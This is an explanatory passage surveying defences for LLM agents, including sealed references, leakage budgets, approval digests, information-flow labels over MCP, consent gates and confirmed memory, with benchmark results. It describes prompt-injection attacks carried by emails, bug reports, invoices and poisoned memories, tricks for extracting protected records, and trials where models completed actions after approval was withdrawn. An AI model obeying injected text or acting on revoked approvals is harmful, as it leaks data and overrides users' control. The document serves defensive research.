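Xu and colleagues tested several budgets in 600 runs each, using three small open models. Cutting the budget from 1.0 to 0.1 reduced the strongest attacker's advantage from 4.8 to 1.2 percentage points, but task success fell from 56.7% to 42.1%. The budget is measured in estimated risk, not in bits, so if the estimate is too low, the agents can reveal more than intended.

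*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ADLER, which uses a budget to limit how much a private document can influence an answer. The budget has a mathematical guarantee, but only for one answer at a time. A small local model reads the document and works with a cloud model that receives only the question and the answer so far. Software on the user's machine measures how much the document changes each word of the answer, compared with what public information alone would have produced, and subtracts that amount from the budget. Once the budget is used up, the document stops influencing the answer.

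ADLER measures its budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%. To keep that chance below one in a thousand, the budget would have to be about 0.006 nats, so the document could barely affect the answer.

In tests, Yuan and colleagues asked for a hidden code 48 times. The code appeared in 46 answers without a budget and in none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The 16-nat result is only an observation, because that budget is larger than the code and so can't guarantee that the code stays hidden. Budgets also add up across answers, so ten answers at 4 nats each could reveal up to 40 nats. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document.

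Limiting the length of messages is simpler. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that can read private source code has no network access and sends questions to a second agent that does. If the first agent could send at most k bytes in total, it could reveal at most 8k bits, whatever the second agent did afterwards. L3M doesn't enforce such a limit yet, and a limit high enough to be useful would still leave room for sensitive data, since 100 bytes can hold 26 nine-digit numbers.

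### SecureClaw's planning summaries

SecureClaw doesn't wait for the agent to ask a question. If the agent needs information for planning, the gateway sends a short summary along with the reference ID. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model:

- Keep at most eight fields or items from each record or list.
- Cut each text field at 512 characters.
- Replace identifiers such as email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens that change at every read.
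- Remove tags and markers that the administrator has listed as suspicious.

These rules are predictable, and hostile text can't make them include anything extra. But they select text by position and form, regardless of sensitivity. The summary would include a diagnosis in the first line of a doctor's note but omit a harmless remark after 512 characters. The limits also apply to each record and field separately, so a summary with eight long text fields could contain over 4,000 characters.

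Ma and Schmid analyse this leak in their Theorem 3. Imagine an adversary who controls the agent and knows two possible versions of every record it will read. The gateway uses either all the first versions or all the second ones, and the adversary tries to tell which from the summaries. For m reads, the adversary's advantage is at most

min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + 2g

An advantage of 0 means the adversary learns nothing useful, and 1 means it can always tell. Each Δ measures how different the two summaries are for one read. Because the rules always give the same summary for the same record, Δ is 0 if the two summaries are identical and 1 if they differ at all. The term g covers the tiny chance, discussed earlier, of guessing a valid reference ID.

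Summaries help an adversary tell two records apart only where they differ, but a single difference can be enough. Two invoices that differ only in an account number that the gateway replaces have the same summary, but if they differ in the first line of the notes, the adversary can tell them apart with certainty. The theorem shows that, apart from lucky guesses and basic information such as a record's type, everything the agent learns about a protected record comes through its summary, but it doesn't show that summaries leak little.

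Ma and Schmid also compared summaries for 122 pairs of records, each differing in one sensitive place. The summaries differed for 35 pairs, or 28.7%. These included every pair where the difference was in text that the rules kept, such as an ordinary subject line, body text before the cutoff, a list item within the limit, or a plain-text name in a transaction. The summaries matched for every pair where the difference was in a recognised email address or web address, in suspicious markers or tags that the rules removed, or beyond the cutoff. The overall percentage depends on which pairs Ma and Schmid chose to test, so it isn't the chance that a real secret will leak. The breakdown suggests that a company should worry more about free-text notes than about account numbers.

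The gateway gives one summary per authorised read but sets no limit on the total. Ma and Schmid mention more precise declassification budgets as a possible improvement.

A summary can also carry hostile instructions, because 512 characters are enough to ask the agent to send a file to a stranger. Removing suspicious markers won't eliminate a plainly worded request. SecureClaw then depends on its approval step to stop the resulting action, whereas a Boolean answer would have kept the request from reaching the agent.

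*Twin Agent* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) instead uses a model to write the summary. One agent reads untrusted content and passes short hints to a second agent that can take important actions. This suits long jobs such as software engineering, where an agent has to revise its approach as it sees new results. A model can choose relevant facts better than fixed rules can, but hostile text can also influence what it writes.

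### Reading the text and asking the user

Sometimes the agent needs the full text. FIDES provides a tool called inspect that puts a variable's contents into the agent's context. This taints the context. From then on, the policy blocks important actions if the text is untrusted and restricts who can receive messages if the text is secret.

Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks run into this problem because they tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended result, because FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a file an attacker has changed. But a user who wrote the file would see only that the agent refused to pay the bill.

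*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES to make such blocks less common. Its agent, Prudentia, can see the label on its context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, Prudentia must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. This encourages it to use the quarantined model where possible.

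If Prudentia opens a variable and taints its context, it opens all the others too. Its variables hide only untrusted text, so hiding the rest has no benefit once the context is untrusted.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data from an untrusted source, which means treating it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an important action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can read it and complete the list without asking again. If the agent plans no important actions after reading, it can skip the endorsement request.

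Endorsing an email once is less tiring than approving each action separately, but it gives the user less control. A user who reviews each action may notice an unexpected payment. To catch the same problem when endorsing the email, they have to find the suspicious instruction in advance, perhaps near the end of a long message. If they miss it, the agent may follow it without a further check.

Kolluri and colleagues' experiments assume that users approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, so they don't test how well people make this decision. Fixed rules determine when the software must ask, so an attacker can't prevent the request but might still influence what the user sees in it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from along with its labels, and leave the design of such requests to future work.

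The matching option for confidential data would let a user declassify a whole document. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which users can judge better when they approve individual tool calls than when they make a blanket decision. For example, a patient might want the agent to send a medical letter to a specialist but not to an employer. By contrast, whether an email is genuine doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so one decision about it can reasonably cover several actions.

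### Releases that can be audited

One objection to all these options is that each release reopens the container. Sealing a record does little to keep a diagnosis secret if the agent can ask whether the patient has diabetes. The agent can also reconstruct other secrets piece by piece by asking repeated questions, as with the nine-digit number.

The usual reply is that a release through a declared interface can be limited and checked. In the strict version described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may suggest a value to release, such as a file path or a time interval, but trusted code has to check it and issue the release. The release records its type, where the value came from, where it may go, and which software approved and checked it. General free-text explanations don't qualify. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a particular sender, destination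 and payload, and allows it only once, although it can't control what the recipient does afterwards.

Narrow releases also seem to reveal much less than ordinary messages. In Xu and colleagues' tests, access to the agents' internal messages and records made the strongest attacker 32.6 percentage points more accurate when agents shared information freely, but only 3.5 points with MNC. Always sending a short receipt also limited the gain to 3.5 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from restricting what a message can contain.

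The reply is therefore convincing for short, typed answers, provided that someone keeps count. Software can count an agent's yes/no questions about a record and stop it after, say, thirty. The reply is less convincing for summaries. A log can show that the gateway released 512 characters, but someone has to read them to learn whether they included the diagnosis. By then, the agent and any company that hosts its model have read them too.

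## Who may open the container, and for which action

Limiting what an agent learns about a sealed value doesn't limit where the agent sends it. An agent that has never read an invoice can still send its reference, INV_42, to a thief. If the trusted software resolves the reference without checking the address, the thief gets the real invoice.

Ma and Schmid tested the effect of this check in a small payment experiment. With SecureClaw's approval step off, an attacker who controlled the agent could raise a payment from $100 to $10,000, redirect it, use a forged approval, or repeat an earlier payment. With the step on, the executor blocked all four attacks and still made the legitimate payment.

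### Trusted decisions and permitted readers

FIDES and Prudentia apply the two checks described earlier, which Kolluri and colleagues call trusted action and permitted flow.

Trusted action requires the agent to decide on the call in a trusted context. Arguments that determine the call's effect, such as the recipient of a payment or message, must also come from trusted sources, but the text of a message need not.

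Permitted flow allows data out only if every recipient may read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data, the condition is

R ⊆ S

Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection. Costa and colleagues point out that an injected instruction can still trigger the call, but it can't send data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

A tool that sends data out could require one specific policy, either of the two, or both. The table shows how each rule treats three requests involving a confidential file.

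| Rule | The user asks to share the file with someone new | Injected text asks to send it to a stranger | After reading untrusted text, the agent sends it to someone who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permitted flow | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Either | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Kolluri and colleagues require only one of the two conditions for tools that send data. A user may have a good reason to share a file with someone new, and in a trusted context the software can treat the sharing as intended by the user. An attacker can't exploit this exception with injected text, because reading the text makes the context untrusted. This property is called robust declassification.

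The "either" rule can let a secret reach the wrong person. The context stays trusted when the data is sealed, so if the agent misunderstands the user and picks the wrong recipient, the software treats that as the user's choice. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't catch such mistakes.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* is stricter, because each checked release applies to only one field of a call. An error log that supplies the path of a file to repair can't also determine which tool is used or establish that someone approved the change, even if it contains the word "approved". In 400 coding trials, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

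### An email that may go only to Alex

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of permitted flow in which nobody is attacking. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the people who may read its reply are

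{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could answer him on its own.

Because the label covers everything the agent has read, the rule would also stop a reply telling Marco only that Alex is on holiday. If the agent had left Priya's email in a container, it could send that reply.

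Microsoft also published a policy for sending messages to a Teams channel, which works in three steps:

1. If the agent made the call in a trusted context, allow it.
2. Otherwise, look up the members of the channel, and allow the message if all of them may read it.
3. Otherwise, ask a human, and list the members who would gain access.

The lookup matters because a channel's name doesn't show who can read it. Alex would also see who is about to receive the information, instead of a general request to approve a message.

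### Preview and commit

SecureClaw distrusts the whole agent, so it can't rely on a trusted context and checks the finished request outside the agent. In the invoice example, these steps tie an approval to one exact request:

1. The agent proposes to send INV_42 to approver@corp.com.
2. The gateway adds the caller and the session. The full request, ρ, also contains the type of action, the inputs and the context, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice.
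3. The gateway writes the request in a fixed form, Canon(ρ), so that the same request always produces the same bytes. From these it computes a keyed digest, h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)).
4. The policy engine checks the request against its rules. If it approves, it issues an approval that contains h, an action number and a time limit. It authenticates the approval with a second key.
5. The executor computes the digest again from the request it is about to run. It checks that this matches the approval, that the approval is authentic and in date, and that nobody has used the action number before. If the action needs the user's confirmation, that must refer to the same request.
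6. The executor checks the restrictions stored with INV_42, replaces the reference with the invoice, and sends the email.

Suppose a hijacked agent gets approval for approver@corp.com and then changes the address to thief@example.com. The new address changes the fixed form, so the executor computes a different digest and refuses the request. The agent can't write the new digest into the old approval without invalidating its authentication, and it doesn't have the key to authenticate a new approval. It can only submit the new request for approval, and the policy engine then checks the thief's address.

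Ma and Schmid prove a limit on the chance that an attacker gets the executor to accept an unapproved, altered or repeated request:

P(success) ≤ P(forged authentication) + P(two requests share a digest)

Both terms are tiny with standard cryptography, but the proof also assumes that every route to the outside goes through the executor and that the fixed form includes everything that can change the effect. If an email tool accepted a blind-copy address that the form left out, an agent could add the thief's address after approval without changing the digest.

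### Approvals that no longer apply

Several widely used agent products have had flaws of this kind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had fixed. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

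SecureClaw's digest protects against both problems if the fixed form includes all the arguments and the version of every file. But someone may also withdraw an approval before the action runs. As Ma and Schmid describe it, the executor doesn't query the policy engine again, so a withdrawn approval seems to remain usable until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the current approval and making the change in one indivisible step, so that the approval can't be withdrawn in between.

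In 36 trials with each of five models, the owner of a service withdrew approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. Capable models usually respect a change when notified, but a service can't assume that the notice will arrive in time. The combined check stopped every unauthorised action, but this follows from its design, because it used the same rule that defined which actions were unauthorised.

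### What still gets through

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on 629 AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o-mini. They ran the same attacks against other defences, including Progent, which limits what each tool may do, and an adapted version of CaMeL.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% |
| Progent | 3.82% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% |
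| CaMeL | 0% |

SecureClaw's 0.64% represents four successful attacks. DRIFT had 15, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between SecureClaw and CaMeL could easily be due to chance, but CaMeL completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Four more runs of SecureClaw with slightly different settings each had between zero and two successful attacks.

None of the 2,000 attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded against SecureClaw, even with newer models. Without SecureClaw, they succeeded 64.6% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus. However, the benchmark used five fixed styles of attack, so it doesn't show what an attacker who adapts to SecureClaw could achieve. Faramesh did equally well on this benchmark but let through more than a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks.

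The earlier tests with the wrong session or caller were part of a set of 25 hostile requests aimed at the approval step. In others, Ma and Schmid changed the recipient, channel or text after approval, altered the authentication, or left out a required confirmation. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. Because the designers chose these cases, the result is good evidence that the checks they planned work, but weaker evidence that they anticipated every kind of attack.

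The four successful AgentDojo attacks stayed within the protocol. The policy engine approved each request, and the executor carried it out exactly. In three cases, the policy permitted the type of action, but the attacker had chosen the person it was directed at, or the policy covered too little of the context. In the fourth, the agent applied a permitted workspace action to the wrong object. A rule that lets an agent send invoices to anyone in the company would have the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which colleague should receive a given invoice.

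Ma and Schmid suggest tying permissions more closely to particular people and objects. This is difficult when the right person appears only in the untrusted data. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email containing an invoice and some requests. An attacker has inserted a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

Trident handles this with a policy template, a rule with a blank that trusted software fills in later. The administrator's template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account from the company's vendor records. A separate model selects the template based on the user's request, before any model reads the email. The software then looks up the caterer's account in those records, so the account number in the email has no effect. Because the template permits only one payment, an attacker can't get around the limit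 with several smaller ones.

The email can still influence which of the listed vendors gets the money, and how much, up to the limit. No trusted record contains the correct amount, so a false invoice for $4,900 from a listed vendor could pass. The user can reduce this risk by setting a lower limit in the request. If a task needs an action outside the rules, *Trident* shows the user the exact call, with untrusted text quoted and marked, and the user can approve that call once. On 45 new tasks that depend on untrusted content, the agent completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a human reviewed the calls that fell outside the rules.

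### Asking the owner of the record

The person who gives the agent its task may not be the person the data is about. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works for Jane and holds records about Mark's mental health. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to see them. The paper's system, FlowSeal, requires Mark's consent before Emily can receive the records.

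The agent first calls ListRecords, which returns the ID, category and owner of each protected record but not its text. To share some of them, it calls RequestAccess with the record IDs, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. FlowSeal then prompts Mark to approve the request. If he does, FlowSeal returns the content for the agent to deliver; otherwise it returns a refusal.

This is weaker than full sealing, because the agent may also read the records through its ordinary tools. FlowSeal therefore intercepts every attempt to write or share something, even if the agent never asked for consent. It blocks messages to blacklisted recipients and allows messages to trusted ones. For other recipients, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so Emily's arguments don't reach it directly.

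Shim and colleagues tested three ways of getting the records without a direct request or a prompt injection. Emily could ask Jane's agent to fill in its part of a shared document. She could give the agent a list of true and false statements about Mark and ask it to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. Or she could ask for a one-word reply by email while a shared page contains instructions for the agent to write the details there. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked. In the comparison system, the instruction to check identities and obtain consent appears only in the agent's prompt.

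| Attack | Instructions in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the two-channel attack, but FlowSeal reduced leaks considerably by either figure. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack exposed 34.7% of items under another defence, PrivacyChecker, and none under FlowSeal.

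The interceptor provides much of the protection. Without it, 28.4% of the items leaked in the shared-document attack. The separate model keeps the system usable. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, only 1.3% leaked, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks, such as giving Emily general advice on supporting Mark. With the model, it completed 72.4%, compared to 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But the model can miss a paraphrase, and FlowSeal can't protect a record that nobody has registered, which is why the agent revealed a health detail in one failed trial.

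FlowSeal also withheld data that it should have released. When the owner was willing to consent, the recipient got 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. The agent asked for consent less often, so many legitimate requests never reached the owner.

The scope of a single consent is also unclear. Shim and colleagues say the recipient becomes trusted for the records named in the request. But in their outline of the interceptor, anything sent to a trusted recipient goes through without a check, and the purpose and channel don't appear in the later decision. If an implementation followed that outline literally, Mark's consent to share one diagnosis could let Emily receive all his records. SecureClaw avoids this by tying each approval to one exact request, but Mark would then have to approve every message separately.

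## Carrying containers across tools, sessions and services

A container is easiest to keep sealed when one program holds it throughout. TACIT could keep a summary sealed across two turns because one server ran both, and FIDES looks up its variable names in a single planner's table. But agents also use tools from several suppliers, resume old conversations and store memories for later.

Suppose the invoice agent sends INV_42 to a translation service run by another company. The service can't translate an identifier, so the trusted software has to send it the real invoice. The service returns a German version as ordinary text. Unless something connects this text to the original, the agent's software won't seal it, and the model will read the translated invoice in full.

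### Labels that travel with a tool call

In June 2026, Microsoft described a way to send labels along with the data. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets either side attach extra information to a message in a field called `_meta`. The agent's software labels the arguments of a tool call, and the tool labels its result based on those arguments and any other source it used. Software that doesn't support the labels can ignore them and still work.

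A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. This example, in Microsoft's format, is for a call that sends a chat message:

```json
"com.github.ifc/labels": {
  "$": {"confidentiality": "public", "integrity": "trusted"},
  "$.arguments.content": {"confidentiality": ["priya", "alex"],
                          "integrity": "untrusted"}
}
```

The symbol `$` stands for the whole call. The agent's context was still trusted when it made the call, because it had never opened the email it was forwarding. The email's text has its own label, which marks it as untrusted and lists the two people who may read it. Any part without a label takes the label of the part that encloses it.

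If the translation service supported these labels, it could return the German invoice with the original list of readers, and the agent's software could seal it again. But a label can't stop the service from keeping a copy, so the software has to check before the call that the translation company may read the invoice.

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code and bug reports. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The labels are meant to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025, in which an attacker uses a public bug report to request information from a private repository, and an agent with access to both copies the information into a public comment. With labels, the agent's context is marked as both untrusted and private once it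 has read the bug report and the private content, and a policy blocks the comment. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

These labels are only a rough guide to who wrote the text. A private repository can contain a bug report that a customer sent by email, and the server would label it as trusted.

### A gateway for servers that don't label their data

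Most servers don't send labels, so Microsoft also released a gateway that sits between them and the agent and adds the labels itself. For each tool on a new server, somebody has to supply three things:

1. **An output schema**, which describes the fields in the tool's results so that the gateway can label them separately.
2. **A labelling function**, written in Python, which works out the labels on the result from the labels on the arguments.
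3. **A policy**, which decides whether to allow a call, block it or ask the user. The developer can write one in Rego, a language for such rules, or choose a built-in one.

For the translation service, the schema would identify the field that contains the translated text. The function would copy the invoice's label to that field, and the policy would allow only documents the translation company may read. This is not difficult for one tool, but a company that connects its agents to dozens of servers has to do it for every tool and keep it up to date. Microsoft itself had covered only selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which handle email and Teams messages.

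A quicker option is to use the annotations that some MCP servers already provide, which can indicate whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts outside systems. Microsoft suggests always allowing read-only tools that stay within a closed set of systems. A read-only tool that contacts outside systems would run only if all its arguments are public, because even a web search sends its search terms outside. Destructive tools might always need the user's approval. To label a tool's results, the software could assume that every argument may appear in them. It would also treat results from outside systems as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

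Annotations are weak evidence because the supplier writes them. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that the standard treats them as hints, which an agent's software must not trust unless it trusts the server. A server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Many servers provide no annotations. The post also cites Willison's warning that some combinations of abilities are dangerous. Even accurate information about one tool can't reveal those combinations.

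An unfamiliar supplier's server could dishonestly label an attacker's text as trusted, and the policy checks would then rely on that false label. A gateway that the agent's owner controls is safer because it can assign the labels without asking the supplier. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) takes a similar approach with SAMOS, which intercepts every MCP tool call at a gateway.

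### What was experimental, and what changed in July

Most of Microsoft's work was still a prototype in June. GitHub's server sent labels only if the user added a special header to its configuration. The code that defined the labels, described on pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) page, left enforcement to a separate service. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, could track labels and check policies only with an experimental setting switched on, and only for selected tools on GitHub's own server.

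Microsoft planned to propose labels and policies as an addition to the MCP standard. GitHub and OpenAI already had a draft proposal for marking trust and sensitivity, one of five related proposals open in March. But the next version of the standard, released on 28 July, doesn't seem to have adopted any of them, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no security labels. Labels in `_meta` are therefore still a private convention used by programs that recognise them, and an ordinary agent will ignore them.

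The July version did make handles more common. MCP used to let a server store session data, so a shopping tool, for example, could track a basket between calls. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed removing sessions. A server that needs to keep data between calls now creates a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. GitHub (2026) updated its server before the official release.

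These handles are for convenience and hide nothing by themselves, since the server can still return the basket's contents in plain text. A handle may also give access to whoever holds it. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an identifier with unlimited power only moves the risk elsewhere, and says that handles need a limited scope, validation and an expiry time. SecureClaw's reference IDs have these protections, but one of the protections ties each ID to a session. The new protocol has no session identifier, so a gateway must track sessions itself to apply this check.

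### The security module in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a security module based on FIDES. After each tool call, the module moves untrusted content into a variable store and gives the agent a reference to it. Before the next call, it checks the agent's context against limits the developer set for that tool. For example, a developer might prevent a tool that writes files from running in an untrusted context, and restrict a tool that posts comments to public data.

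To use hidden text, the agent sends a question and one or more references to a quarantined model. According to Microsoft's documentation, the answer is also untrusted and goes into the store. The agent can also open a variable directly with another tool, which logs the access. The developer has to connect the quarantined model, or the module returns placeholder text instead of real answers.

Automatic hiding applies to untrusted content, not to secrets. For example, an agent that applied the default rule to GitHub's labels would hide a public repository's bug reports from the model, even though anyone can read them, and let the model read a private repository's source code.

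Microsoft's announcement listed several limits, including that unlabelled tools defaulted to trusted and public. The current documentation changes that default to untrusted and public, but elsewhere it says that an unlabelled tool's result takes the combined label of its inputs. If a user types a web address and an unlabelled tool fetches the page, the page would be untrusted under the first rule and could be trusted under the second. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by declaring that everything the tool returns is untrusted.

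Taint also builds up over a run unless the developer removes the text that caused it. Automatic hiding should prevent this for untrusted text, but visible private data still restricts what the agent can do. Microsoft was considering separate labels for each message, and labels that could become less restrictive when software condenses an old conversation.

The quarantined model responds only once per request. If its summary of a bug report omits the error message, the agent can send another question, but the model won't have access to the previous one. Approval requests showed the user the blocked tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full history behind that label. The module was available only in Python.

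### Using yesterday's results without reading them

A saved conversation may still contain the name #read_emails_0 the next day, but the software can't look up the emails it refers to unless it also saved the table of values. If the software saves the emails themselves in an ordinary memory file, the model may read them in the next session as the agent's own notes, including any instructions that the container had kept from it.

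*SPA*, published in August 2026, uses an invoice to illustrate the problem. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent needs to find the right invoice without reading text that an attacker may have written. SPA therefore divides each stored result into three parts:

| Part | For the invoice | What SPA uses it for |
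|---|---|---|
| Value | The vendor, amount and account number | Running the plan |
| Label | Private and untrusted | Checking the plan before it runs |
| Description | The fields, what they mean, why the agent fetched them and which request they came from | Choosing which result to reuse |

The planning model receives only the description. It wrote the explanations on Monday, before any tool had returned the invoice, so the invoice's text couldn't influence them. On Tuesday, it writes a complete plan that retrieves the stored result and passes the account number to the payment tool. Software then checks the whole plan using the label saved on Monday, and rejects it if the payment tool requires trusted arguments.

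As in FIDES, this blocks genuine invoices along with altered ones. The cost was large in tests. The researchers split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model:

| What the planner sees of earlier results | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
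| Descriptions | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the loss in performance came from the label checks, which rejected about 45% of the plans. Hiding the stored values added little. With label checks on, the planner used descriptions to retrieve the right earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed. The rate falls to 73.4% if misses include cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything.

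The attack figures are much weaker evidence. Few attacks succeeded even when the planner could read the stored values, so hiding them could not have lowered the success rate by much. The injected instructions mainly targeted the current request and weren't designed to stay in memory and take effect later. The 0.2% also includes two travel runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

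SPA can also hide suppliers' tool descriptions, since a malicious supplier could put instructions in them. In this mode, the planner invents the tools it needs, and software matches them to real ones afterwards. The matching failed in about three-quarters of the trials, so this protection isn't practical yet.

### Memory that the user has to confirm

In *PerMIT*, a memory system from October 2026 (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), only text that the user typed and values that the user or a verifier model has confirmed count as trusted. All tool results enter memory as untrusted, and the agent can use them once they have been confirmed. The system is meant to keep hostile text from the agent, but the agent can still read any secret that the user types.

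Their example takes place over two sessions:

1. In the first session, the agent searches the web for a dentist, Dr. Lee. One page contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. PerMIT stores the page and gives the agent a handle.
2. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to the user's sister. A quarantined model searches the untrusted memories, and the agent gets another handle.
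3. The agent calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the handle as the message.
4. PerMIT displays the exact text behind the handle, its source and the tool that would receive it. If the text is the planted instruction, the verifier can reject it. If it is the phone number, the verifier can accept it, and PerMIT sends the email.
5. PerMIT saves the accepted number as a new, trusted copy. The agent can now read the number and email it again without asking, but using it with a different tool that can take sensitive actions requires another confirmation.

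In step 2, the agent gets the same kind of handle whether or not the search found anything. In the earlier FIDES example, the agent could choose a Slack channel just from seeing that a list was empty. PerMIT prevents this, but the agent may then plan around a memory that doesn't exist.

#### What the proofs cover

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties. The first, action integrity, means that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone confirmed for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input, random choices and timing but different untrusted memories:

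D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

Here D is everything PerMIT displayed for confirmation, together with the decisions, and B is what the agent did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent does the same thing in both. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing something that appears on the confirmation screen or in the record of decisions.

A computer checked each step of the proofs for the single-user system, using the language Lean. The proofs don't show that a verifier will make good decisions, or that a company's software matches the model. Jiang and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in another defence they tested. Its email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record, but its sending tool checked a different record, where the session was still marked as trusted. Four attacks succeeded in runs with this fault, although the logs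 don't show whether poisoned memories caused them.

A confirmation in PerMIT is also broader than an approval in SecureClaw, which applies to one exact request. PerMIT ties a confirmation to one value and one tool, but not to the other arguments or to which argument holds the value. If a user confirms an email address as text in a message, the agent may later use it as the recipient of another message.

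#### Testing with dormant instructions

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email enters the agent's memory and takes effect when the user mentions a sensitive topic, such as health or tax, in a later session. With an ordinary searchable memory and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases with Kimi-K2.5, 20% with GPT-5.4, 10% with GLM-5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With PerMIT and a model as the verifier, no attack succeeded.

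When the verifier accepted every request, the rates were only 10% for Kimi and GLM-5 and zero for the other two. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the rest of the system, such as the quarantined model that searches the memory, rather than the verifier's judgement. The benchmark has only 20 test cases for each kind of memory, so a model that failed one test in ten on average would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. The verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests with these four models.

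PerMIT can share confirmed memories between users. In the tested version, a memory that ten users have confirmed becomes available to everyone without further approval. A memory that a user rejects goes to a panel of later users. If the attacker controls two accounts and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned memory at least 60% of the time, a given attempt has at most a 0.9% chance of success. In a trial with AI agents as the users, none of 12 planted instructions passed. But the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. This is likely if they all run on the same model, as they did in each run of the trial.

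## What leaks while the container stays sealed

A person can sometimes work out a sealed value by watching what the agent does. Suppose a clinic's agent handles test results, each in its own container. The agent can ask trusted software whether a result is positive, and it emails a specialist about a referral only if it is. The specialist is allowed to know the result, so the email breaks no rule. But a receptionist who can open the clinic's log of outgoing mail, which lists recipients and times but no text, can tell which patients tested positive.

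A direct flow would copy the result, or something computed from it, into a place where the receptionist could read it. Here the flow is indirect, because the receptionist infers the result from which actions the agent took. Researchers also call these explicit and implicit flows.

If an agent sends an email only when a result is positive, an empty log reveals that the result is negative. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains why this is a problem for software that checks a program as it runs. When the agent sends nothing, the software has no action to check. It also can't detect the leak by comparing that run with one where the result was positive, because it observes only the run that happened.

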